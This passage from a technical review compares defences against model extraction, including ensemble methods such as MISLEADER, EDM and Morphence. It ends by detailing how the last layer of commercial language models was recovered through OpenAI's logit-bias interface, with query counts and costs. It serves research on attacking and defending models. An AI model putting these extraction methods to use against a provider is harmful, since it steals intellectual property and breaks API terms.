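MISLEADER reduced clone accuracy in every row and had the best result in all but one. Two other defences did better against the ResNet clone trained on CIFAR-100 labels.

The large falls seen when the attacker uses probabilities overstate the protection, because that attacker can keep only the most likely label and run the attack for labels instead. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's best result then falls from 87.4% to 71.0%, a loss of 16 points instead of 47. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 72.6% to 55.8%, a loss of 17 points. The attack for labels also used far fewer queries. An earlier defence, *Isolation and Induction* (2023), showed the same weakness on CIFAR-100. It was very effective against attackers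 who trained on probabilities but performed poorly against those who trained on labels.

On handwritten digits, clone accuracy in the data-free attack on probabilities fell from 98.8% to 11.8%, close to the 10% or so that guessing would give. Ten times as many queries raised it only to 14.1%, which suggests that the generator never produced useful images. But MISLEADER still classifies real digits correctly 98.9% of the time, so an attacker who had some handwritten digits could submit them and get nearly perfect labels.

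The Knockoff Nets attack, which uses existing pictures, did better on the digits, with a clone accuracy of 40.4%. On CIFAR-10, MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of this attack's clone from 85.4% to 54.9%, while EDM reduced it to 68.5%. The figures for EDM and for no defence are identical to those published in 2021 by Kariyappa and colleagues, who tested networks of a different design. Some of the gap between MISLEADER and EDM may therefore come from differences in the networks and the set-up.

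### How much is due to the ensemble?

Cheng and colleagues replaced one network with three and trained each of the three to resist imitation. They don't report results for an average of three ordinary networks, or of three distilled without the attacker term, so their experiments don't separate the effects of the two changes. Every ensemble has three members, including in the appendix's tests on handwritten digits, the Knockoff Nets attack and different query budgets. The results therefore don't show whether ten members would resist extraction better than three.

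The other defences in the table give some indirect evidence that most of the fall in clone accuracy is possible without an ensemble. In ten of the twelve rows, the best of them comes within four points of MISLEADER or beats it. Of the three strongest, MeCo and ACT retrain the target, and DNF is a network that can output a prediction from an early layer. The clearest exception is the DenseNet clone on CIFAR-10 with probabilities, where MISLEADER leads by more than 15 points.

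Cheng and colleagues also attacked the members one at a time. The clone was considerably more accurate when its design matched the member's. They conclude that a mixture of designs makes it harder for any single clone to match the service. This is the paper's best evidence that the ensemble itself contributes to resisting extraction, although it comes from single members under one kind of attack.

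Oliynyk and colleagues found that the clone's design should suit the attacker's data and doesn't need to match the target's design. They attacked SimpleNet, a small network with 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 labels. A SimpleNet clone agreed with it on 90.6% of test pictures, and a larger ResNet-34 clone agreed on 92.0%. The larger clone had an advantage because it was first trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, but real attackers can use ImageNet too.

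In MISLEADER, the simulated clone has the same design as the ensemble member it attacks, so some setting of its weights copies that member exactly. A perfect simulated attacker would find that setting, and the second term of the training objective would then be zero whatever the provider did, leaving only ordinary distillation. Any protection from this term must therefore come from limits in the attacker's training or data, which a better attacker may not share.

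### Two theorems that don't guarantee protection

Cheng and colleagues support the defence with two theorems. One bounds how far the provider's objective, measured on a finite sample, can differ from its value over all inputs from the same source. The bound indicates how reliable the provider's measurements are, but doesn't show that the clone will perform poorly.

The other theorem concerns data-free attacks. Let $\mathcal{L}$ again measure disagreement, between the target and the finished clone, on realistic inputs *P* and on generated inputs $P_g$. The theorem states that

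$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\mathcal{L}-\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\,\mathcal{L}\,\Big|\;\le\; 2\rho L\, W_1(P,P_g),$$

where ρ and *L* limit how quickly the disagreement measure and the two models can change, and $W_1$ is a distance between the two kinds of input. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of different designs may push the generated pictures further from realistic ones, which increases the right-hand side and makes imitation harder.

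But the right-hand side is only an upper limit on the gap. If the limit rises from 0.2 to 2, the gap can grow but doesn't have to. A clone that matches the target everywhere has zero disagreement on both kinds of input, so its gap is zero however far apart the two kinds are. To guarantee protection, a theorem would need a lower limit on the clone's error. Neither theorem includes the number of models in the ensemble.

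### Attackers stronger than those in the tests

Published attacks rely on widely different assumptions. Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed 47 papers on attacks against image classifiers and found that only a small fraction can be compared with each other, and that few define their threat model explicitly. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* notes that researchers generally study defences for language models separately from methods of bypassing them.

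The attacks used to test MISLEADER on CIFAR-10 labels needed 8 million queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* achieved comparable or better results against undefended targets with at most 45,000, fewer than the 50,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. Its clones saw only labels. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 clones, which had earlier training on ImageNet, when the target was a ResNet-34 with 93.6% accuracy:

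| Attacker's pictures | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original CIFAR-10 pictures | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| CINIC-10, other data for the same task | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

With the original pictures, the clone was more accurate than its target. The generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model, so an attacker with no photographs could produce them. Oliynyk and colleagues estimate that the attack using generated pictures needs about a hundredth as many queries as earlier data-free attacks with comparable results.

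Attackers can use ensembles too. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues trained five clones of different designs on the same answers. In each round, they sent the service the pictures on which the five were least certain or disagreed most. After the last query, they continued training on unlabelled pictures that all five confidently put in the same class. With 30,000 queries for labels, drawn from 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, the five clones voting together reached 83.1% on CIFAR-10. The target's accuracy was 92.2%, and choosing queries at random gave 75.6%. Training five clones instead of one takes more computation but no extra queries, because all five learn from the same answers.

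Cheng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who evolve with the defence to future work. An adaptive attacker would probably submit realistic pictures and train on the labels. About 95% of the labels for CIFAR-10 pictures would be correct, because the provider has to keep the service accurate for honest users. The attacker could also give the clone three branches with the same designs as the ensemble's three members. Nobody appears to have tried this against MISLEADER, and its training objective might still make the labels less useful on pictures unlike the provider's own.

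A provider could deliberately return less accurate labels, but this also harms honest users. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested its attack, which uses only labels and few queries, against a defence that changes 10% of a model's predictions at random, and reports that the attack remained difficult to stop. Limits on suspicious customers are also easier to avoid than tests with a single attacker suggest. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) showed that attackers could trivially bypass PRADA, a detector that monitors each customer separately, by spreading queries over several accounts.

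## Letting a different member answer each query

Cloning works because similar pictures usually get similar answers, so a clone that fits the attacker's pictures tends to be right about other pictures too. Kariyappa and colleagues designed the Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM) to break this pattern. Its members are trained to disagree on out-of-distribution pictures, and a secret hash selects which member answers each query. An attacker who queries with such pictures therefore gets answers that can change abruptly between similar pictures, and a clone trained on those answers does poorly on the real task.

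### Training the members to disagree

The members train together, learning to classify the labelled training pictures in the usual way while also learning to give different probabilities from one another on a second set of unlabelled, unrelated pictures. Agreement between two members is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their lists of probabilities, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if no class gets any probability from both members.

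Kariyappa and colleagues want to reduce the similarity of the most similar pair. That quantity doesn't change smoothly, because a different pair can suddenly become the most similar, and standard training methods need a smooth quantity. They therefore use an approximation called the diversity loss:

$$\text{DivLoss} = \log \sum_{1 \le a < b \le k} \exp\big(\cos(\tilde y_a, \tilde y_b)\big),$$

where $\tilde y_a$ is member *a*'s list of probabilities for an unrelated picture. The full training objective adds this to the ordinary classification error, averaged over the members:

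$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\hat y_i, y) + \lambda_D \cdot \text{DivLoss}\right].$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is member *i*'s answer to a training picture with true label *y*, and the constant $\lambda_D$ sets how much disagreement counts.

In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and a fox, the similarity is 0.995 between members 1 and 2, 0.675 between members 1 and 3, and 0.710 between members 2 and 3, which gives a diversity loss of 1.90. If one member gave probability 1 to "cat", another to "dog" and the third to "fox", all three similarities would be 0 and the loss would be log 3, or 1.10, the lowest possible value for three members.

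The formula also implies a limit on how many members can disagree completely with one another. Probabilities can't be negative, so two members have zero similarity only if no class gets probability from both. A ten-class task can therefore have at most ten such members, and a yes-or-no task can have at most two.

The provider doesn't know which pictures an attacker will send, so it trains the members to disagree on substitute pictures. For the CIFAR-10 members, Kariyappa and colleagues used Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, and then attacked with pictures from CIFAR-100. The members' answers to the attacker's pictures were much less alike than those of an ordinary ensemble, so the disagreement carried over to pictures they had not trained on. The researchers allowed accuracy for honest users to fall by at most half a percentage point, and found that even large values of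 $\lambda_D$ had almost no effect on it.

### A hash that tolerates small changes

EDM needs a hash that tolerates small changes to the picture. A cryptographic hash is unsuitable because it gives an unrelated value when a single pixel changes, so an attacker could collect all five members' answers to nearly the same picture and average them.

Kariyappa and colleagues build one from a small classifier trained on a secret, unrelated task, because a classifier's answer usually survives such changes. For the ensembles that classify photographs, the secret task is reading house numbers. If the hash network's most likely class is *c*, with probability *p*, the hash for a ten-class secret task is

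$$H(x) = 2c + \left\lfloor 2 \cdot \frac{10p - 1}{9} \right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the network classifies a photograph of a dog as a "7" with probability 0.60. The second term is then 1 and the hash is 15, which leaves no remainder when divided by 5, so member 1 answers. It doesn't matter that the photograph contains no 7. A slightly rotated copy might get a "7" with probability 0.58, which gives the same hash and the same member. If the probability fell below 0.55, the hash would be 14 and member 5 would answer.

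To test this, they randomly altered CIFAR-10 images and counted how often each member would have answered. Their hash sent more of the altered copies to a single member than an older image hash or the cryptographic hash SHA-1 did.

EDM needs five training runs and five times the memory, but only one member has to run for each answer. The hash network for CIFAR-10 adds about 2.5% to the computation. Selection therefore takes much less computation than averaging, at least for single queries. *Isolation and Induction* points out that EDM's released code runs every member when it receives a batch of pictures. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest placing the members on different machines and sending each picture only to the machine that holds the member chosen to answer it.

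### Diversity matters more than number

The main test used the Knockoff Nets attack, in which the attacker made at most 50,000 queries and received probabilities in return. The attacker sent pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), digits to a classifier of clothing (FashionMNIST), and indoor scenes to a classifier of 17 kinds of flower (Flowers-17). The CIFAR-10 classifier received images from CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 classifier received images from CIFAR-10. The table shows the clones' accuracy in percent. Both ensembles have five members and let one member answer each query.

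| Data set | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | EDM | EDM, attacker averages five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2 | 88.0 | 51.3 | 72.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 34.8 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0 | 50.4 | 41.2 | 51.0 |
| Flowers-17 | 69.9 | 54.8 | 30.2 | 54.8 |

Switching between five ordinary members lowered the clone's accuracy by only two points on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Adding the diversity loss lowered it by another 37 points on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. Separately trained networks that learned the same task give similar answers even to unrelated pictures, so switching between them barely changes the answers the attacker receives. Flowers-17 is a partial exception, where switching between ordinary members alone lowered the clone's accuracy by 15 points. Every ensemble in these tests had five members, so the results don't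 show whether ten would do better.

The defence also worked when the service returned only labels. Clone accuracy fell from 61.2% to 41.3% on MNIST and from 73.6% to 55.0% on CIFAR-10. Giving the clone a larger network made little difference, except on Flowers-17, where the larger clone did much worse. Kariyappa and colleagues also doubled the query budget to 100,000, but their largest set of query pictures had only 70,000, so this test provides little evidence about an attacker with far more queries.

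How well EDM protects a model depends heavily on the pictures the attacker sends. Jacobian-Based Dataset Augmentation (JBDA) starts from a small number of real training pictures and alters them to change the clone's prediction. On FashionMNIST, its clone reached 73.3% against the single network and 72.3% against EDM, whereas the attacker who sent digits to EDM got 15.3%. The altered pictures still resemble the training data, on which EDM's members agree. On CIFAR-10, JBDA failed, reaching about 22% with or without the defence.

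### The designers' own adaptive attack

An attacker who knows how EDM works would try to average its members' answers. Kariyappa and colleagues tested this by making five altered copies of each picture, with random rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing and changes of colour and brightness. They then trained the clone on the average of the five answers. This takes five times as many queries, or 250,000 for 50,000 pictures.

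The attack regained about half of the accuracy that EDM had taken away on MNIST, 62% of it on Flowers-17 and 83% of it on CIFAR-100 (last column of the table). On CIFAR-100, the clone ended only two points below a clone of the single network. The attack gained nothing on FashionMNIST and did worse than the simple attack on CIFAR-10.

Kariyappa and colleagues give two reasons why averaging falls short. The hash sends most altered copies to the same member, so the five answers often don't come from all five members. Alterations large enough to change the member can also change each member's answer, so the average no longer describes the original picture. They don't explain why averaging gave no gain on two data sets. On FashionMNIST there was little to regain, since digits are poor material for learning about clothing even without a defence. On CIFAR-10, the errors from altering the pictures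 may have outweighed the benefit of averaging. An attack on the single network with the same altered copies would have helped to separate these effects, but they don't report one.

Five copies of each picture is also a small number. Suppose each copy has an 80% chance of going to the original member and a 5% chance of going to each of the other four. All five copies then reach the same member 33% of the time, and an attacker needs about 42 copies of a picture on average to get an answer from every member. For 50,000 pictures, that is 2.1 million queries, which is fewer than many data-free attacks use.

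Averaging over altered copies has since become a standard way to attack defences that disturb a model's answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls it the Smoothing Attack and credits it to work from 2022, and *QUEEN* (2024) includes a similar attack in its tests. An attacker no longer has to develop the method for EDM.

### Tests by other groups

Later tests found much weaker protection. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with a different network design and, for some tasks, more suitable query images. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested EDM against seven data-free attacks, with 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 10 million on CIFAR-100. The table gives clone accuracy in percent when the service returned probabilities. DFME is the data-free attack by Truong and colleagues. DisGUIDE, the strongest of the seven, trains two clones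 and looks for images on which they disagree.

| Test | Target | Attacker's pictures | Single network | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Isolation and Induction* | MNIST | handwritten letters | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| | FashionMNIST | handwritten characters | 71.6 | 21.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.6 | 72.3 |
| | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 50.9 | 43.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | generated (DFME) | 88.1 | 83.7 |
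| | CIFAR-10 | generated (DisGUIDE) | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| | CIFAR-100 | generated (DisGUIDE) | 69.5 | 63.2 |
| | ImageNet | generated (DisGUIDE) | 61.6 | 57.5 |

On MNIST, the amount by which EDM lowered the clone's accuracy shrank from 39 points to half a point. The 2023 attacker sent letters instead of clothing and didn't need to know anything about the defence. Letters are made of the same pen strokes as digits, which probably made the members' answers to them more consistent. As in the original paper, the members had trained to disagree on Japanese characters, but this evidently didn't help against Latin letters. On FashionMNIST, EDM still lowered the clone's accuracy by 50 points.

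EDM again gave little protection against JBDA. On MNIST, the JBDA clone of EDM reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the clone of the single network.

Against the data-free attacks on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that EDM lowered clone accuracy by three to seven points. On ImageNet, it took about four points from the strongest attack and nearly two from the service's own accuracy. A short derivation suggests why attackers with millions of queries fare better. If each of *k* members is equally likely to answer a query *x*, the clone output *g* that minimises the average squared error

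$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert g - f_i(x) \rVert^2$$

is the mean of the members' outputs. The same is true of the error measure commonly used to train classifiers. EDM's hash isn't random, but a clone that can't predict the hash faces much the same problem across many similar pictures. With enough data, its best strategy is to learn the average, so for this attacker the selecting ensemble behaves like an averaged one. With 50,000 pictures, the clone is more likely to fit the jumps themselves.

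A comparison in *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks more favourable to EDM but isn't a new test of it. The clone accuracies listed for EDM match the 2021 figures to the last digit, while the undefended baselines differ from those of 2021. On Flowers-17, the gap between the two grows from 40 points to 52 only because the undefended clone is more accurate.

### Choosing a model at random

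Switching between models is older than EDM. In 2012, *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* proposed a spam filter that alternates at random between two classifiers, each using a different small set of features, to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Alternating lowered its accuracy on ordinary mail from 98.4% to 96.2%. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014), in *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, drew a new linear classifier for every query. They first learned a distribution of classifiers such that any one drawn from it would be accurate.

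*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) examines how much such randomness can achieve when the service returns only labels. Suppose a service with two classes gives the wrong label with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half for every input. The attacker can send each query several times and keep the most frequent label. If an attack needs *q* queries without the randomness, and fails with probability at most δ, the repeated version needs

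$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries and fails with probability at most 2δ. For a fixed ρ, the cost therefore grows only slightly faster than *q*.

More efficient methods exist. In one experiment, an attack recovered a linear classifier with 64 inputs in 900 queries when all the labels were correct. When the service flipped 40% of the labels at random, a noise-tolerant attack took 36,546 queries. At Amazon's price at the time, the cost rose from $0.09 to $3.65.

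Drawing a new classifier for each query was harder to beat. Near the decision boundary, the drawn classifiers disagree almost evenly, so ρ approaches one half and repeating a query stops helping the attacker. Attacks that construct their own queries to close in on the boundary failed to recover the classifier, but simpler methods that learn from randomly chosen inputs still succeeded. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) concludes from this line of theory that a reasonably accurate model always leaks information that can lead to its extraction, even when its answers are randomised.

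### Recovering the members' parameters

EDM defends only against cloning, and no known experiment tests whether an ensemble that picks one member to answer each query protects its members' weights. The estimates below are derived from how single networks are extracted, and they assume raw, high-precision outputs unless stated otherwise.

Consider first a service that picks a member at random for every query. The attacker sends the same input repeatedly. Separately trained members almost never give exactly the same raw output, so each new number reveals another member. This is the classic problem of collecting a full set of coupons, and the average number of tries is

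$$k\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac1k\right).$$

For five members this is 11.4 tries, for ten it is 29.3, and for a hundred it is 519.

The attacker also has to match each answer at one input with the same member's answer at the next. Take the two small members from the section on averaging, which compute 4 max(0, *x* − 1) + 1 and 2 max(0, −*x* + 3) + 5. Repeated queries at *x* = 2 return either 5 or 7, and at *x* = 2.01 they return either 5.04 or 6.98. The 5 belongs with 5.04 and the 7 with 6.98, because each member's output changes only slightly between such close inputs. These pairs give slopes of 4 and −2, so the attacker can follow each member separately. The two outputs are equal at *x* = 7/3, but the attacker can still tell the members apart there by their slopes. When each answer has ten outputs, two members are very unlikely to agree on all of them at the same input.

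With five members, the attacker needs an average of five queries to get an answer from a particular one. The 784–128–1 network that took 3 million queries to extract on its own would take about 15 million as a member of such an ensemble. Extracting all five in turn would take about 75 million, or fewer if the attacker reuses answers from other members. Extracting one member takes a number of queries proportional to the ensemble's size, *k*, and the number for extracting all of them grows at most with the square of *k*. Each answer comes from a single member, so the attacker doesn't lose precision as they would if the ensemble averaged its members' outputs.

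If the service returns only labels, EDM's diversity may make the members easier to distinguish. On a meaningless input, five diverse members might each give a different label, so that each label appears in about a fifth of the answers. When one member's label changes, its old label disappears from the answers. After repeating the query 21 times without seeing that label, the attacker can be 99% sure it has gone. With ordinary members, which often agree, the attacker would have to detect a change in how often a label appears, which takes more repetitions.

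If a secret hash of the input chooses the member, an attacker who repeats a query always reaches the same one. But a cryptographic hash would give almost the same result as random choice, because the attacker could change the input by a billionth to have the member chosen again.

EDM's tolerant hash avoids this, but it also helps cryptanalytic extraction. The attacker measures slopes a tiny distance to either side of a critical point, and steps that small almost never change the hash. One member therefore answers all of these probes, and the attacker can measure the neuron as if that member were the only model. The output usually jumps when a step crosses into another member's region, whereas only its slope changes at a critical point, so the attacker can tell the two apart.

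The attacker still has to work out which neurons belong to the same member. All the bends found in one region, up to the nearest jump, come from the same member. A first-layer neuron has the same signature at all its critical points, so if one signature appears in two separate regions, the same member almost certainly answers in both. The attacker can link regions by their shared signatures and so sort the neurons by member without learning the hash.

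The number of queries should again grow roughly in proportion to *k*. If each of five members answers in a fifth of the input space, a random search finds only about a fifth of any one member's critical points, but it also finds about a fifth of each of the others'. Five 784–128–1 members would take somewhat more than 15 million queries, since the attacker also has to subdivide each search line wherever the output jumps. Neurons in deeper layers could be harder to find if their critical surfaces lie mostly in other members' regions.

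A complete copy of the service would also have to include the hash network, whose decision boundaries the attacker can observe as jumps in the output. But an attacker who wants a good classifier can ignore the hash network and use any one member. The members' design is probably a greater obstacle than the selection rule. EDM's CIFAR-10 members are 16-layer convolutional networks in which some connections skip layers, while published attacks have recovered the weights of much simpler networks.

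### Replacing the members before the attacker finishes

A provider could also replace the members regularly. Amich and Eshete (2021) built such a system, *Morphence*, to protect against misleading inputs, not extraction. They note that a fixed set of models gives an attacker time to work out which model answers which query. After a set number of queries, Morphence therefore replaces its whole pool of models with a new one prepared in advance.

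Each pool in their main experiments has ten models. They make each one by adding random noise to a shared base model's weights and retraining the result on its own altered version of the training data. They then also train some of the models on misleading inputs. All ten models process each query, and the service returns the most confident model's answer. Small changes to the input rarely alter which model is most confident, so the same model would answer most probes around a given input, as happens with EDM.

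In the experiments, a pool expired after 1,000 queries, far fewer than the roughly 600,000 that current parameter recovery needed for a 784–32–1 network. Even after allowing for rescaling, that network has more than 25,000 unknowns of 64 bits each, and each answer gives at most one 64-bit number. An attacker with no other information therefore needs more than 25,000 answers to determine them all. Replacing the pool could thus guarantee protection against parameter recovery, which adding members doesn't, provided that the new weights are unrelated to the old ones.

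Producing pools that quickly is difficult. If a pool takes time $T_n$ to produce, the service takes time $T_q$ per query, and *K* pools are waiting, Amich and Eshete require that

$$K \cdot Q_{max} \cdot T_q > T_n ,$$

where $Q_{max}$ is the number of queries each pool answers. Suppose training a pool takes an hour, the service answers 100 queries per second, and ten pools are waiting. Each pool then has to answer at least 36,000 queries, which takes six minutes. But the ten pools would be used up within an hour, while the provider produced only one new one. To continue indefinitely, the provider would need either ten pools in production at once or a limit of 360,000 queries per pool. The higher limit is still below the 600,000 queries of the 2020 attack, but a more efficient attack could beat it.

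The cost per query would also rise steeply. At the $1 per thousand queries assumed earlier, the provider would earn one dollar from a pool that expires after 1,000 queries, and would have to train ten models with that dollar.

Morphence's new models also resemble the old ones, since they all come from the same base model. Amich and Eshete created misleading inputs by querying the first pool and tried them on later ones. On CIFAR-10, about 79% of the inputs that had fooled the first pool still worked, compared with about 13% on MNIST. This similarity might also help an attacker recover parameters. Carlini and colleagues used rough weights to predict where a neuron's critical points lie and then searched nearby. Rough weights from an expired pool might serve the same purpose, though nobody appears to have tested this. Training every pool from scratch would avoid the problem but take longer.

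Replacing the pool does little to prevent cloning, because every pool has to label the same realistic pictures correctly, so the attacker can combine labels from as many pools as necessary. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 82.3% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels for original pictures, as many as one pool answers in its lifetime. In two of their attacks, Amich and Eshete trained a clone of Morphence and used it to create misleading inputs. On CIFAR-10, Morphence correctly classified 40% to 41% of the inputs created with the simpler method, compared with 39% for a single network trained to resist such inputs and 17% for an undefended one. Amich and Eshete don't report the clone's accuracy.

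## Language models behind an API

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why the attacks on ReLU networks don't work on large language models. A language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount to measure a slope. Language models also contain components that the attacks can't handle, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output end and recovered the last layer of two commercial models. No other published attack is known to have recovered parameters of a commercial language model.

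### How the answers reveal the last layer

A language model converts the text so far, *p*, into a list of *h* numbers called the hidden state, *g*(*p*). Its last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix *W* to produce one logit for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z(p) = W\,g(p).$$

The hidden width *h* is much smaller than *V*. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, *h* is 8,192 and *V* is 32,000.

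For example, suppose *V* = 3, *h* = 1 and *W* = (1, 2, 0). Every logit vector is then a multiple of *W*, such as (3, 6, 0) or (−1, −2, 0), so they all lie on one line, whose direction gives *W* up to scale. In a real model, they lie in a space of *h* dimensions. If an attacker collects logit vectors for different prompts, the first *h* are generally linearly independent, and every later one is a linear combination of those.

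Rounding makes this only approximately true, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the vectors' singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction. On public models, the drop gave the width almost exactly, for example 2,047 instead of 2,048 for Pythia-1.4B. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the attack found 757 dimensions instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757.

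The same calculation yields the last layer in the form *WG*, where *G* is an unknown invertible *h* × *h* matrix. The logits can't determine *G*, because a model with last layer *WG* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*g*(*p*) would give the same logits. An attacker can narrow down *G*, as Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. Modern models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, which puts the logits on an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown. But the number of queries needed for the fit grows with the cube of *h*, according to Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*.

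### The attack on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's API didn't return logits. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The attack uses a large bias *B* to push four tokens into the top five alongside a reference token *R*. If token *i* then has log-probability $y_i$ and the reference token has $y_R$, their original logits differ by

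$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B .$$

With a bias of 20 and log-probabilities of −1 and −18, the token's logit is 3 below the reference token's.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes 12,500 queries per prompt. Attacking a model with *h* = 2,048 takes slightly more than 2,048 prompts, or about 26 million queries in total. Finding just the width takes about 1 million queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than *h* tokens for each prompt.

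| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. With the best choice of *G*, the recovered weights of ada and babbage had a typical error of 7 × 10⁻⁴ or less. For the other three models, the researchers estimated the cost of recovering the layer but didn't run that part of the attack.

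### What providers changed, and what still leaks

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues suggest several defences, none of which involves ensembles. They include removing the bias option, adding noise to the logits, and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. The last would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers returned only the log-probability of each token the model produced and no longer accepted a bias. Some models still return more. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano. According to an error message quoted in another thread, *GPT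 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

Ellis and colleagues also built NightVision, an attack for the restricted interfaces that estimates a model's width but does not recover its weights. It sends each of thousands of strange prompts many times, until most of the prompts have produced the same large set of tokens. The log-probabilities of those tokens form a matrix whose singular values indicate the width. On 32 public models, the estimate was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The attack typically needs between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens, which would cost $100,000 to $1 million at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

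Interfaces that hide probabilities can still leak the last layer through other outputs. Finlayson and colleagues approximated it from complete rankings of the vocabulary, though a provider can prevent this by returning only a short list of the top-ranked tokens. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the last layer of a small public model using a logit bias and the chosen tokens.

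No published attack has recovered the full parameters of a large language model through queries. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer, and *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) says earlier attacks had stolen only isolated components. Khilar argues that queries can never recover some weights. In a toy model whose inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. However, an attacker could build a working copy without recovering those weights.

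### What an ensemble would change

No one is known to have tested the last-layer attack on an ensemble, but the effects can be worked out algebraically. The table shows them for four hypothetical models with *h* = 2,048 and a shared vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, behind an interface like OpenAI's in early 2024.

| How the service answers | Dimensions the logit vectors fill | Queries | What the attacker recovers |
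|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2,048 | 26 million | its last layer |
| Mean of four models' logits | up to 8,192 | 102 million | the four last layers, mixed together |
| One of four models, chosen by a hash of the prompt | four spaces of 2,048 | 105 million | each last layer separately |
| One of four models, chosen at random for every query | four spaces of 2,048 | 284 million | each last layer separately |
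| Mean of four models' probabilities | no limit at 8,192 | unknown | nothing by the published method |

Averaging the logits of *k* models gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} W_j\, g_j(p) = \frac{1}{k}\begin{pmatrix} W_1 & \cdots & W_k \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} g_1(p) \\ \vdots \\ g_k(p) \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the same form as a single model of width *kh*. The attacker therefore needs *k* times as many logit vectors. At babbage's price per query, recovering the layer would cost $48 instead of $12. Finding only the width grows faster, with the square of *k*, because the attacker needs *k* times as many prompts and *k* times as many tokens for each. Four members raise that cost from about 1 million queries to 17 million.

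The rank could also be lower than *kh*. If one member's hidden state were always a fixed linear function of another's, $g_2 = M g_1$, their combined logits would be $(W_1 + W_2 M)\,g_1$, and the two would look like one model. This relation may partly hold for models trained on similar text, which would make the drop in the singular values less sharp.

With enough members, the attack fails completely. The rank can't exceed *V*, so once *kh* reaches *V* the answers can fill the whole space and there is no drop to find. That takes 25 members for the models in the table, but only four for models with the dimensions of the largest LLaMA, since 4 × 8,192 is more than 32,000. This protection takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to run every member for every token. Carlini and colleagues describe a way to mislead an attacker about the width with much less computation, by widening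 the last layer of a single model and feeding random noise into the extra dimensions.

Averaging also hides which directions belong to which member. Suppose the example with three tokens and *h* = 1 has a second member with *W* = (0, 1, 3). If the two hidden states vary independently, the averages fill a plane. Members with (1, 3, 3) and (1, 1, −3) would fill the same plane, so the attacker can't tell which pair produced it. In the larger example, the unknown matrix *G* is 8,192 × 8,192 and mixes all four members.

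An attacker could in principle separate the ensemble's members, because each member's hidden state has a fixed length and so satisfies its own quadratic equation. But finding those equations means solving for about 33.6 million coefficients, and just storing the linear system would take about 9 million gigabytes. This makes separating the members impractical, but an attacker can copy the joint layer without doing so.

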